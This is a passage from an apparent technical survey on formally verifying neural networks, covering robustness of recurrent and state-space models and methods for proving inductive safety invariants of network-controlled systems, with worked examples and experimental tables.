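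Verifiers enclose this surface between two planes. Older methods choose each plane separately. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that chooses both together, so that the solid between them has a small volume and surface area. The table compares the paper's tool, DeepPrism, with two earlier tools on LSTMs that read an image of a handwritten digit in several parts. It shows the percentage of images for which each tool proved that small changes to the pixels cannot alter the answer.

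| Steps | Layers | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 40% | 45% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 25% | 49% | 68% |
| 4 | 3 | 20% | 25% | 59% |
| 7 | 1 | 7% | 14% | 53% |

DeepPrism's advantage is much smaller on speech, where it was never more than three percentage points ahead of Prover. The advantage also shrinks when both tools divide the surface into regions and use several planes. Even DeepPrism's results fell by 30 percentage points when the number of steps rose from four to seven.

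Errors build up in this way because the approximation at one step becomes part of the input to the next. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) try to remove the most damaging errors by splitting unstable neurons into cases. They rank the neurons by their estimated effect on the answer and split the top-ranked ones in time order, earliest first, because a split at an early step also tightens the bounds at every later step.

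Lin and Hong increased the permitted change to each input until ordinary bound propagation failed, and then tested whether splitting could complete the proof. For one ReLU network with 64 hidden neurons, splitting completed the proof for 32 of 50 images when the network read each image in 8 steps, but for only 12 when it read each in 32 steps. With tanh instead of ReLU, it did so for 30 images at 8 steps and 4 at 32 steps. They limit the number of splits, and a fixed number removes a smaller share of the total error as the sequence gets longer.

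These methods can give tighter results over a few steps, but they do not replace inductive invariants because they must repeat their calculation for each additional step. The bound "m ≤ 6" in the earlier example takes one check and holds for any number of steps.

### State-space models

Researchers have proposed state-space models as an alternative to transformers for processing language. Like recurrent networks, these models carry a memory from one step to the next. A layer updates its memory h by the rule

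new h = g(x) · h + u(x),

where the input x determines both the factor g and the increment u. For any given input, the update is linear in the old memory. The layer applies nonlinear functions to its output, but these do not feed back into its own memory.

This simple rule is still enough to make verification undecidable in general. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) shows that an algorithm for deciding whether a given model accepts at least one input sequence, of any length, could also decide whether a two-counter machine halts. The input sequence encodes a supposed run of the machine, the memory keeps a running total for each counter, and the rest of the model checks that every step is legal. The model therefore accepts some sequence exactly when the machine halts.

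The proof needs counters that can grow without limit. If the model stores each number with a fixed number of bits, its memory has only finitely many states and the question becomes decidable. Alsmann and Lange prove that if such a model accepts any sequence, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the size of the model and the number of bits. If the length of the input is limited instead, the question is NP-complete, provided that the limit's value, rather than its number of digits, counts toward the size of the problem.

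Particular models can have simple proofs even though the general problem is undecidable. If g always lies between −0.9 and 0.9 and u between −1 and 1, a memory value that starts at 0 never exceeds 10 in size, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. This bound is inductive, so it holds for sequences of any length. It is an open question whether such bounds are tight enough to prove useful properties of real state-space models, and Alsmann and Lange describe the formal verification of these models as largely unexplored.

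## Checking an invariant of a system controlled by a network

In a neural-network-controlled system, the loop lies outside the network. Write s for the state, a for the network's action and s′ for the state that follows. For a candidate invariant I, consecution becomes

I(s) ∧ a = N(s) ∧ Env(s, a, s′) ⇒ I(s′),

where N is the network and Env lists the new states that can follow from s and a. Initiation and safety do not mention the network, so consecution is the hard part.

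An SMT solver accepts this formula, but every neuron adds an equation and a choice between on and off, and the solver soon runs out of time. A network verifier can handle the neurons but not the environment. Zhou and Tripakis first tried to write the environment into the conditions of the query. But a rule such as x′ = x + 0.1a adds an input of the network to an output, and the verifiers they considered do not accept conditions that combine the two. They then tried to add the environment to the network as extra layers, but the verifiers did not support the operations this required. Extra layers also cannot easily represent an unpredictable environment, because a network gives only one output for each input.

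### A bridge between two provers

Zhou and Tripakis split the formula in two with an intermediate statement B, which they call a bridge:

- Network part: I(s) ∧ a = N(s) ⇒ B(s, a)
- Environment part: B(s, a) ∧ Env(s, a, s′) ⇒ I(s′)

If both parts hold, so does consecution. The network part suits a network verifier. The environment part does not contain N, so an SMT solver can check it.

The bridge has to be chosen well. In the earlier example of the counter, the environment resets s to 0 if a ≥ 0 and adds 1 to s otherwise. Suppose the network outputs −1 when s is 0, 1 or 2, and 1 when s is 3. Then the candidate "0 ≤ s ≤ 3" is inductive.

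A bridge that mentions only the output can say no more than "a = −1 or a = 1", because the network produces both values. This allows s = 3 with a = −1, which leads to s′ = 4, so the environment part fails. Any other output-only bridge that satisfies the network part must also allow both values, so it fails as well. The bridge has to record which output belongs to which state:

(0 ≤ s ≤ 2 ∧ a = −1) ∨ (s = 3 ∧ a = 1).

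With this bridge, the new state is 1, 2 or 3 in the left-hand case and 0 in the right-hand case, so the environment part holds.

The contract for the car in a crosswind has the same role and also relates the network's output c to its inputs. A bound on c alone would not be enough, because the car has to steer one way near the left edge of the road and the other way near the right edge.

If I is inductive, a bridge always exists, since "I(s) and a = N(s)" satisfies both parts. But with that choice, the SMT query contains the whole network again.

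### Building the bridge piece by piece

Zhou and Tripakis's algorithm builds a bridge automatically. It keeps a list of regions still to check, which initially contains only the whole candidate I.

1. Take a region p from the list and use bound propagation to find a range that contains every output of the network on p.
2. Ask the SMT solver whether every step from a state in p, with any action in that range, ends inside I. If so, add "s is in p and a is in the range" to the bridge as one of its alternatives.
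3. Otherwise, ask whether every such step ends outside I. If so, stop: the candidate is not inductive.
4. If neither is true, split p into smaller regions and add them to the list.

When the list is empty, the candidate is inductive. The network part needs no separate check, because the regions cover I and each range contains the network's true outputs.

The table follows the algorithm on the counter, assuming that bound propagation finds the exact smallest and largest outputs.

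| Region | Range of a | Possible next values of s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | −1 to 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Split |
| 0 to 1 | −1 | 1, 2 | Proved |
| 2 to 3 | −1 to 1 | 0, 3, 4 | Split |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | Proved |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Proved |

A "no" in step 2 does not refute the candidate, because the range may pair a state with an action that the network never takes there, such as s = 3 with a = −1. A "yes" in step 3 refutes it, because if every action in the range leads outside I, so does the network's actual action. For instance, if the network output −1 at s = 3, the last region would lead only to 4.

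The algorithm may never stop if the state can take infinitely many values. Suppose the candidate is 0 ≤ s ≤ 1, the network computes a = 1 − s, and the environment sets s′ = s + a. Every step leads to exactly 1, so the candidate is inductive. But on a region of width w, the solver uses only the ranges of s and a, which allow s + a to be anything from 1 − w to 1 + w. Only some of these values satisfy the candidate, so the algorithm splits the region, and the same thing happens in each half however small w becomes.

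Leaving a margin solves the problem. If the network computes a = 0.9 − s instead, the sum is at most 0.9 + w, so any region no wider than 0.1 passes. Halving the interval four times makes the regions narrow enough.

### Results on a two-dimensional maze

Zhou and Tripakis tested the method on an object that moves through a two-dimensional maze. The network takes the object's position (x, y) and outputs (a, b), and the environment sets x′ = x + 0.1a and y′ = y + 0.1b. The object must stay within 0.22 ≤ x ≤ 0.98 and 0.54 ≤ y ≤ 0.98. The candidate invariant is the slightly smaller rectangle 0.25 ≤ x ≤ 0.95 and 0.55 ≤ y ≤ 0.95. In another version of the maze, the environment multiplies each move by an unpredictable factor between 0.5 and 1.

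The table compares their algorithm with running the SMT solver Z3 once on the whole formula. Times are in seconds, and the limit was one hour.

| Hidden neurons | Single check, exact moves | Split check, exact moves | Single check, unpredictable moves | Split check, unpredictable moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 52 | 0.73 | 40 | 0.83 |
| 2 × 48 | 410 | 0.52 | 3,002 | 0.42 |
| 2 × 56 | 1,204 | 0.42 | timeout | 0.46 |
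| 2 × 128 | timeout | 2.21 (refuted) | timeout | 1.43 |
| 2 × 512 | timeout | 3.04 | timeout | 2.30 |
| 2 × 1,024 | timeout | 1.94 | timeout | 5.23 |

The single check timed out on every network larger than two layers of 56, while the split check always finished within six seconds. The split check's time depends more on the number of splits than on the size of the network. With exact moves, the largest network needed 38 splits, while the smaller one with layers of 512 needed 60.

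These conditions are favourable, however. The state has only two variables, so splitting a rectangle at the midpoint of both sides gives four pieces. With 12 state variables, the same rule would give 4,096. The unpredictable moves are also a weaker test than they seem, because if a full move keeps the object inside a rectangle, so does any part of that move. The shortened moves therefore cannot break a candidate that survives the full ones.

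Zhou and Tripakis also chose the candidate themselves and used the same rectangle for every network. Their algorithm finds the bridge, which automates the check, but it does not search for an invariant. When the candidate fails, as it did for one network with layers of 128 neurons, the algorithm does not propose another. That network may still be safe, because the object may never reach the states from which it would leave the rectangle.

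### Reusing a safety proof from control theory

For some systems, engineers have already proved an invariant without a particular network in mind. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) shows how to reuse such a proof. Differential dynamic logic describes systems that combine a program's discrete steps with continuous motion. Its users often prove the safety of a control envelope, a rule that specifies the allowed actions in each state without choosing among them.

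In one example, a car follows another car travelling at constant speed. The envelope always allows full braking, and it allows other accelerations when the gap and closing speed meet certain conditions. A proof in the logic establishes an invariant. If the invariant holds when the controller makes a decision, then whichever allowed action it takes, the cars do not collide before its next decision, and the invariant still holds then.

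The proof in the logic already covers the environment part, including the continuous motion between decisions, for every controller that obeys the envelope. The only remaining check is that the network chooses an allowed action in every state that satisfies the invariant. If it does, the system is safe for an unlimited time. A new network requires repeating only this check.

The conditions are usually not linear. If the gap closes at speed v and the rear car brakes at rate B, the gap shrinks by v²/(2B) before it stops closing, so the condition contains v². Teuber and colleagues therefore enclose each curved condition between straight pieces and send the resulting linear queries to an ordinary network verifier. When the verifier reports a counterexample, they fix the activation pattern, which makes the network linear in that region, and an SMT solver checks the original condition there. This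 removes false alarms, and the method is complete for ReLU networks.

They applied the method to eight networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each network has 270 ReLU neurons, and the advice depends on what the system advised before. For another aircraft in level flight, the method proved two of the networks safe, in about 20 minutes each, although it left out the advice "clear of conflict". In each of the other six, it found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions with counterexamples. In one counterexample, the network advised the pilot to climb and then to descend, which led to a near collision six seconds later. A less thorough search with the other aircraft climbing or descending also found counterexamples for the two networks proved safe for level flight.

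In another experiment, a network that steered an airship through wind performed very well on average. But the method showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the state space, where only unlikely gusts would cause trouble. Tests with random wind had not revealed this.

The method requires someone to have already proved a suitable envelope. Teuber and colleagues say the main obstacle to further case studies is a shortage of networks that are safe for unlimited time. An envelope may also forbid some harmless actions, so a network that breaks it may still be safe.

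### Following the states instead

Reachability analysis can check safety without a candidate invariant. It starts with the set of initial states, computes a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that many steps.

Zhou and Tripakis ran two reachability tools, NNV and JuliaReach, on the maze with exact moves for 50 steps. Each tool finished within seconds but failed to prove safety for two of the nine networks, because the computed sets were so large that they extended beyond the safe region. Both tools did prove safety for the network on which the candidate invariant failed. This is possible because reachability analysis considers only states near those the system actually reaches, whereas a candidate must pass the check in every state it covers. However, the reachability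 proof covers only the 50 steps analyzed.

The analysis can also run backward from the unsafe states. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward analysis. A backward analysis has to distinguish states that may reach a target from states that must reach it. Suppose each step adds an unpredictable number between −1 and 1 to s, and the target is s ≥ 10. A state with s ≥ 9 may reach the target in one step, but only a state with s ≥ 11 must do so.

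To prove that a system avoids the unsafe states, FABRIC computes a set containing every state that may reach them within the last few steps. The forward analysis then has to avoid the unsafe states until those steps begin and end outside this set. To prove that the system reaches a goal, FABRIC needs a set containing only states that must reach the goal, and the forward analysis has to end inside it. The proofs therefore remain valid if the first set is larger than necessary or the second is smaller.

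Backward analysis is harder because the location of the earlier states is not known in advance. FABRIC starts with the whole region where the system operates, computes bounds on the states that can step into the target, and repeats the calculation within those bounds. To find states that must reach a goal, it picks a candidate box, for example from sample points that end up in the goal, and then confirms it by forward analysis.

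The table shows how long it took to prove both kinds of property for the largest controller of each system. Each FABRIC time is the total of two separate runs, while forward analysis needs only one.

| System | Steps | Forward only (seconds) | FABRIC (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart (TORA) | 20 | 3 | 26 |
| Car (Unicycle) | 50 | 2,928 | 793 |
| Aircraft orientation (Attitude) | 10 | 7,223 | 14,841 |

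Combining forward and backward analysis saved time only on the car problem, and better forward analysis may matter more. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, which encloses the environment's functions between linear bounds, as network verifiers do with activation functions, and applies branch and bound to all the steps together. On a similar car problem, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, compared with 3,941 seconds for the forward method that FABRIC uses.

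CLIPPER also shows that a network verifier's methods can now handle the environment as well as the network, which Zhou and Tripakis could not achieve with the tools they tried. It proved the properties of six of the eight competition problems whose properties are true, over 20 to 50 steps. It failed on a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a spacecraft docking problem. All these proofs are for discrete-time versions of the systems, so they do not directly cover continuous motion.

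### Putting the two proofs together

Splitting the proof between two programs creates a risk that the statement one program proves differs slightly from the one the other assumes. Teuber and colleagues proved that their two parts fit together, but Daggitt and colleagues point out that this proof is on paper and no program checks it.

Daggitt and colleagues use a language called Vehicle to reduce this risk. The user writes the network's contract once. Vehicle translates it into queries for the network verifier Marabou and into a statement for an interactive theorem prover, which checks each step of a proof that a person writes. They connected Vehicle to four such provers (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra) and proved in each that the car in a crosswind stays on the road for an unlimited time.

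They also proved the safety of a device that gives repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. After each dose, the concentration in the blood rises to a peak and then decays. The network reads five facts about the patient, including the current concentration, and chooses the next dose. Its contract is:

current concentration + peak caused by the new dose ≤ safe limit.

The proof is by induction on the number of doses. The device waits between doses for at least as long as one dose takes to peak, so the contributions of all earlier doses have stopped rising when it gives a new one. From then on, their total is at most the concentration at that moment, and the new dose adds at most its own peak. By the contract, the sum stays within the limit until the next dose.

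The height of the peak depends on exponentials, which Marabou cannot handle. The contract therefore uses fractions slightly above or below the exact values, and Rocq proves that these bounds are correct. Marabou then has to check only linear conditions. It verified a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, which Daggitt and colleagues had trained to satisfy the contract. The whole proof in Rocq is about 1,200 lines long. It shows that the device never gives an overdose under a simplified model of the body. It does not show that the treatment works, because a network that always chose a dose of zero would satisfy the same contract.

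The theorem provers treat the network as an unknown function and accept the contract as an axiom or assumption, because Marabou has reported that it holds. An error in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation could therefore make the final theorem false for the real device, even if every step in Rocq is correct. *Vancomycert* describes this link between verifier and theorem prover as a central challenge. Daggitt and colleagues suggest that network verifiers could produce proofs for the theorem prover to check, but Vehicle does not yet support this.

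## Finding an invariant for a system controlled by a network

Zhou and Tripakis's split check requires the user to supply a candidate invariant, but other methods search for one among polynomials, groups of states, unions of boxes or neural networks. These methods prove different properties, and some of their proofs do not cover the network acting alone.

### An invariant interval in one dimension

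A system whose state is a single number s is enough to show the differences. In each step the environment doubles s and adds the action a:

s′ = 2s + a.

The action can be anything from −4.5 to 4.5, and s must stay between −6 and 6. The controller is a network with two ReLU neurons:

N(s) = ReLU(3 − 2s) − ReLU(−3 − 2s) − 3.

It outputs −2s when s is between −1.5 and 1.5, −3 when s is larger, and 3 when s is smaller.

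We look for a number c such that "−c ≤ s ≤ c" is inductive. If c is at most 1.5, every state in the interval moves to 0, so the interval is inductive. If c is larger, the state s = c moves to 2c − 3, which is at most c only if c ≤ 3. The widest inductive interval of this form is therefore from −3 to 3, so a system that starts between −2 and 2 stays safe forever. A system that starts at 3.5 moves to 4, then 5, then 7, which is unsafe.

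A different controller could have prevented this, since the action −4 takes 3.5 to 3. Some allowed action can keep s between −c and c whenever 2c − 4.5 ≤ c, so c can be as large as 4.5. A set is a controlled invariant set if, from each of its states, some allowed action keeps the system in the set. The interval from −4.5 to 4.5 is a controlled invariant set, but it is not an invariant of the system with this network, because the network does not take the necessary actions.

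### A simple program as a guard

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, do not try to prove anything about the network. They build a much simpler program that imitates it, find an invariant for the program, and let the program overrule the network when necessary. The program's action is usually a weighted sum of the state variables, which leaves only the weights to find. The search works as follows:

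1. Pick a starting state that no invariant covers yet, and take all the starting states as the region to handle.
2. Fit the program's weights. Begin with zeros, change them slightly at random, run the program in simulation, and move towards weights that score better. The score falls as the program's actions differ more from the network's, and falls sharply if the program reaches an unsafe state.
3. Search for an invariant that proves the program safe from every starting state in the region.
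4. If the search fails, halve the region's size around the chosen state and go back to step 2.
5. If it succeeds, store the program with its invariant. Ask an SMT solver for a starting state that no stored invariant covers. If there is one, go back to step 1 with that state. Otherwise stop.

This is a form of counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, in which one component proposes a solution, another checks it, and each failure guides the next proposal. The counterexamples here are the uncovered starting states in step 5, which determine where the next program has to work but not what the invariant is.

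The invariant comes from a template, E(s) ≤ 0, where E is a polynomial with unknown coefficients. The user sets its highest degree, which was 4 in most of the experiments. A solver looks for coefficients that meet three conditions:

- E is positive at every unsafe state.
- E is zero or negative at every starting state.
- E never increases when the program takes a step.

The last condition is stricter than consecution, which only requires E to stay at or below zero. But with these conditions, any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution, and efficient methods exist for such problems. The solver proves that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares.

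Suppose the one-dimensional system can start anywhere between −3.5 and 3.5, and the search has produced the program a = −1.2s. Then s′ = 0.8s. The polynomial E(s) = s² − 12.25 meets the first two conditions. It also meets the third, because

E(s) − E(s′) = s² − 0.64s² = (0.6s)².

The program therefore keeps s between −3.5 and 3.5.

At run time, the guard predicts where the network's action would lead. If the next state satisfies the invariant, the guard allows the action. Otherwise, it uses the program's action. At s = 3.5, the network would move the state to 4, so the guard uses the program's action, −4.2, which leads to 2.8. The network then takes the state to 2.6, 2.2, 1.4 and 0 without further interventions.

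The invariant holds for the network and guard together because every action the guard allows or substitutes keeps the state within the invariant. This argument assumes nothing about the network, so it would be valid even if the network produced random numbers. It does not cover the network alone, which is unsafe from 3.5.

The proof also depends on the model of the environment. Zhu and colleagues treat motion as a series of short straight steps and replace some functions with polynomial approximations. Their model can include disturbances within known bounds, but a device that departs from it by more than those bounds could leave the invariant.

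One weighted sum is not always enough to cover every starting state. For an oscillator with position x and velocity y, the first program was 0.39x − 1.41y, and its invariant did not cover the starting state x = 2.249, y = 2. The search then found a second program, 0.88x − 2.34y, and the two invariants together covered every starting state. The combined program uses the first formula where the first invariant holds and the second formula elsewhere. The disjunction of the invariants is inductive because each formula keeps the state within its own invariant.

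The search may never end, since the regions can keep shrinking. In the experiments, however, it succeeded on all 15 systems, in between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes. Zhu and colleagues then simulated each system 1,000 times for 5,000 steps, with and without the guard. These are five of the systems on which the network sometimes failed:

| System | State variables | Failures without the guard | Interventions by the guard | Extra running time |
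|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.65% |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.66% |
| Eight cars in convoy | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% |
| Oscillator with a filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% |

The guard prevented all the failures. On seven other systems the network never failed and the guard never intervened, but checking each action still added 2% to 9% to the running time.

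Even on the oscillator, the guard changed fewer than 2% of the 5 million actions. There can be far more interventions than failures because a network may repeat a bad action as soon as it regains control. In the convoy, the guard often had to correct several actions in a row before the cars reached a state that the network could handle. Zhu and colleagues found that 74% of the interventions on the oscillator prevented an unsafe action and the rest were unnecessary.

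The verified program could control the system by itself, but it performs worse than the guarded network. The cart took an average of 1,913 steps to settle under the program and 681 under the guarded network. The network also helps to find the program. When Zhu and colleagues limited the pendulum's actions to between −1 and 1, they could not train a safe linear program directly, but they quickly found one by imitating a network.

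A polynomial of higher degree can describe a larger invariant, so the guard intervenes less, but the solver has more coefficients to find. With 16 variables, a polynomial has 153 coefficients at degree 2, 4,845 at degree 4 and 735,471 at degree 8. For the convoy, the solver found invariants at degrees 2 and 4 but ran out of time after two hours at degree 8. For the pendulum, a polynomial of degree 2 was too simple, but degrees 4 and 8 both worked.

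A new guard can also adapt an old network to new conditions. After Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, a network trained for the original weight failed 77 times in 1,000 runs. They took under ten minutes to produce a guard that prevented these failures, while training a network of that size took at least 25. The guard intervened 8,748 times, though, or almost nine times per run.

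### Grouping states by predicates

Proving that a network is safe without a guard requires analysing the network's own decisions. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann did this in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2022) by grouping states by which predicates from a list they satisfy, as in ordinary predicate abstraction. They call the network a policy because it chooses the action in each state.

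The search for reachable groups works as before, except that each step must use the action the network chooses. For each group it has reached, the method uses an SMT solver to check whether the network's action in some state of the group can lead to a state in another group. If none of the reached groups contains an unsafe state, together they form an inductive invariant, which proves that the system is safe with this network. These queries include the network and can take a long time, so Vinzent and colleagues first try simpler tests that may make a query unnecessary.

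In an earlier poster with the same title, Vinzent and Hoffmann (2021) consider systems whose variables are whole numbers in a bounded range and change by linear rules. Our example fits if we restrict s to whole numbers. Let s start between −2 and 2, and suppose the predicates are "−4 ≤ s ≤ 4" and "−6 ≤ s ≤ 6". These divide the states into three groups: states up to 4 in size, states of size 5 or 6, and larger, unsafe states. The first group contains 4, which the network takes to 5, so the method adds the second group. That group contains 5, which the network takes to 7, so the method also adds the unsafe group.

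This is a false alarm, because the system never reaches 4 from its starting states. It occurs because the predicates do not separate 4 from the states the system does reach. With the extra predicate "−3 ≤ s ≤ 3", the starting states belong to a group that the system never leaves, and the proof succeeds.

The policy matters as much as the predicates. If the method allowed every action available in the environment, the action 4.5 would take s = 3 to 10.5, and even the better predicates would fail. (In the whole-number version, the action 4 takes it to 10.) *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) reports that the method did better on planning problems than predicate abstraction that ignores the policy, and was more widely applicable than listing every state or checking a limited number of steps. But the review also notes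 that the user had to supply the predicates, which adds a lot of work, and that most of the method's speed improvements apply only to ReLU networks.

Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated the choice of predicates. When their tool finds a path through the groups to an unsafe state, it checks whether the real system can follow that path. If not, it adds predicates that rule the path out and tries again. A path may be impossible because the environment's rules do not allow it from the starting states, or because the rules allow it but it requires an action that the network would not take. Ordinary predicate abstraction only has to handle the first problem, so Vinzent and colleagues developed two ways of handling the second. In their experiments, theirs was the only tool that proved any policies safe, and the alternatives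 included nuXmv, a leading general-purpose tool for verifying transition systems.

The choice of predicates still affects how well this works. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies how to choose them to suit the particular policy.

### Removing boxes from the safe region

A controlled invariant set is a set of safe states in which some controller, not necessarily the given network, can keep the system. The union of two such sets is also controlled invariant, because an action that keeps the state in either set keeps it in their union. The union of all of them is therefore the largest controlled invariant set. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) approximates this largest set from inside with a union of boxes.

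The neural network in this work models the dynamics (how the state changes after an action), either entirely or as a correction to known equations. It is not the controller. The method leaves the choice of action open and checks whether a suitable one exists.

The algorithm starts with the whole permitted region as the current set. It keeps a box of states if a single action takes every state in the box to somewhere in the current set. If it finds no such action, it halves the box and tests each half, discarding boxes that still fail at a minimum size. It repeats the process with the smaller set until a round changes nothing.

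Our example shows the procedure if we use boxes of width 1 from the beginning. Here s can again be any real number.

| Round | Set at the start of the round | Boxes removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 to 6 | −6 to −5, 5 to 6 |
| 2 | −5 to 5 | −5 to −4, 4 to 5 |
| 3 | −4 to 4 | none |

In round 1, the algorithm removes the box from 5 to 6 because even the strongest action, −4.5, takes it to the interval from 5.5 to 7.5, which is not inside the set. The box from 4 to 5 stays because the action −4.25 takes it to the interval from 3.75 to 5.75, which is inside the set. In round 2 the set ends at 5, and no allowed action keeps the whole box from 4 to 5 below that limit, so the algorithm removes it too. The remaining boxes all pass in round 3.

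The result, −4 to 4, lies inside the true answer, −4.5 to 4.5. Narrower boxes would bring it closer.

There are infinitely many possible actions, but Ye and colleagues need to test only finitely many. They bound the network's output between linear functions of the action, which gives a box that contains all possible next states. As the action varies, this box moves, and it can enter or leave the current set only when one of its sides crosses the side of a box in the set. These crossings divide the range of actions into finitely many pieces. Whether the box lies inside the set doesn't change within a piece, so testing one action per piece is enough.

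The procedure removes boxes much as Houdini removes candidates. The box from 4 to 5 passed in round 1 only because the box from 5 to 6 was still there, just as one candidate can support another. A box that fails against some set also fails against any smaller set, so the procedure never needs to test it again. With boxes of a fixed size, the procedure therefore finds the largest union of boxes that can pass, for the same reason that Houdini finds the largest inductive set of candidates.

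Removing a candidate allows more states in Houdini, which joins its candidates with "and", but fewer in the method of Ye and colleagues, which joins its boxes with "or". Houdini's final set always includes the starting states, but the user has to check whether it excludes the unsafe ones. The final set from Ye and colleagues' method is always safe but may not include the starting states, so the user has to check that it does.

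They also run a similar procedure to find states that are certainly outside the largest set. It marks a box if every action leads out of the permitted region or into boxes already marked. Using smaller boxes leaves fewer states that neither procedure can classify.

Ye and colleagues tested the method on two systems, each with two state variables. In the first, a small network with hidden layers of 8 and 4 neurons models a car that has to stay in its lane. Computing the invariant set took under four seconds, even with the region divided into 1,024 parts per side. In the second, a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons models a swirling current that carries an object along. Computing the invariant set for this system took 80 seconds with 1,024 parts per side and 34 minutes with 4,096.

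The guarantee applies to the network's model of the dynamics, which may differ from the real system. Ye and colleagues leave uncertainty about the dynamics to future work. The result also does not show that an existing controller is safe. In our example, a controller that picks suitable actions can keep the system between −4 and 4 forever, but with the network N, the system leaves that interval if it starts at 3.5. The set could be the basis for a guard, since the method finds which actions are acceptable in each box.

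Boxes can also produce an invariant for a particular controller. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) presents ReachECO, a tool for controllers that divide the state space into cells and use one action in each cell. ReachECO starts with boxes around the starting states and, at each step, calculates boxes that contain the possible next states. If all the boxes at one step lie inside those of the step before, the earlier boxes form an inductive invariant. If all the boxes calculated up to then are also safe, the controller is safe for an unlimited time.

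If the boxes reach an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for a different action that avoids it, going back to earlier steps if necessary, and changes the controller only in the cells concerned. In our example, the first box is −3.5 to 3.5, and the original network's next three boxes are −4 to 4, −5 to 5 and −7 to 7. Suppose we change the action from −3 to −4 for states between 3 and 3.5, and from 3 to 4 for states between −3.5 and −3. The second box is then −3 to 3, which lies inside the first, so the proof is complete. Zhu and colleagues' guard runs beside the network, whereas ReachECO changes the controller itself, and the proof covers the repaired controller on its own.

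ReachECO always stops, but it may return "unknown". Kresse and colleagues report successful repairs on three control problems.

### Training a second network as the invariant

A polynomial or a union of boxes may have the wrong shape for a particular system. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes research that represents the invariant with a neural network instead. This network is a certificate, meaning a function whose properties prove something about the system. It is separate from any network that controls the system.

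To prove safety, we can train a network V and use "V(s) ≤ 0" as the invariant. This formula must meet the usual conditions of initiation, consecution and safety. Abate calls such requirements proof rules.

The search is again counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, but now each counterexample goes into the training of the invariant:

1. Train V on a finite set of sample states, with a penalty for every violation of the rules.
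2. Ask an SMT solver whether any state at all violates a rule.
3. If so, add the state it returns to the samples and train again. If not, the invariant is proved.

For our example, starting between −2 and 2, a network with two ReLU neurons can represent

V(s) = ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s) − c,

which equals |s| − c. Suppose the samples are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and training gives c = 3.4. The controller takes these samples to 0, 0, 1 and 3, where V is negative, so there is no penalty. The candidate is still false. The solver finds s = 3.3, where V is −0.1, and the next state is 3.6, where V is 0.2. After adding 3.3 to the samples, suppose training lowers c to 2.8. From any state between −2.8 and 2.8, the next state is at most 2.6 in size, so this candidate passes.

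Houdini can only remove formulas from a finite list, so it must stop. Here each failure can lead to a new candidate, and there are infinitely many choices of weights, so the procedure itself does not guarantee that it will stop. Abate nevertheless reports that this approach works on many different problems. FOSSIL, a tool by Abate and colleagues, uses it to find several kinds of certificate.

Abate explains that many certificates in control theory prove only that a suitable action exists in each state. The user then has to calculate one while the system runs, for instance by solving an optimisation problem. Other methods, including a later version of FOSSIL, train a controller and its certificate together, so the proof covers the actions the controller actually takes.

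The main difficulty is that the solver has to reason about the certificate as well as the system. If the controller is also a network, each query may contain both networks. Marzari and colleagues conclude that learned certificates move the burden of verification rather than remove it. Abate describes one attempt to handle larger systems by replacing the solver with a statistical guarantee calculated from the training samples. This avoids the difficult queries but does not prove that the rules hold in every state.

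### Size of the systems and strength of the guarantees

The methods have different requirements for the network, so their experiments are not directly comparable. Abate's overview gives no figures for the size of systems or networks.

| Method | State variables | Network | What the invariant proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program as a guard (Zhu and colleagues) | 2 to 18 | Controller with 440 to 2,100 hidden neurons | The network is safe with its guard |
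| Policy predicate abstraction (Vinzent and colleagues) | Whole numbers in a bounded range | Controller, mainly with ReLU | The network is safe alone |
| Union of boxes (Ye and colleagues) | 2 | Model of the dynamics with 12 to 768 hidden neurons | Some safe action always exists |
| Trained certificate (Abate) | Real numbers | Certificate, and sometimes the controller | The controller is safe, or some safe action always exists |

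All four guarantees last for an unlimited time, provided that the model of the environment is correct.

Zhu and colleagues could use the largest controllers because their method only runs the network, without analyzing its neurons. Their method is limited instead by the number of state variables, because more variables give the polynomial more coefficients. The union of boxes is more sensitive to the number of variables. With each side divided into 1,024 parts, there are about a million of the smallest boxes for two variables and about 10¹² for four. Halving only the boxes that fail avoids testing many of these, but the boundary of the invariant set may still need a very large number.

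## Compact proofs: bounds from an explanation of a small transformer

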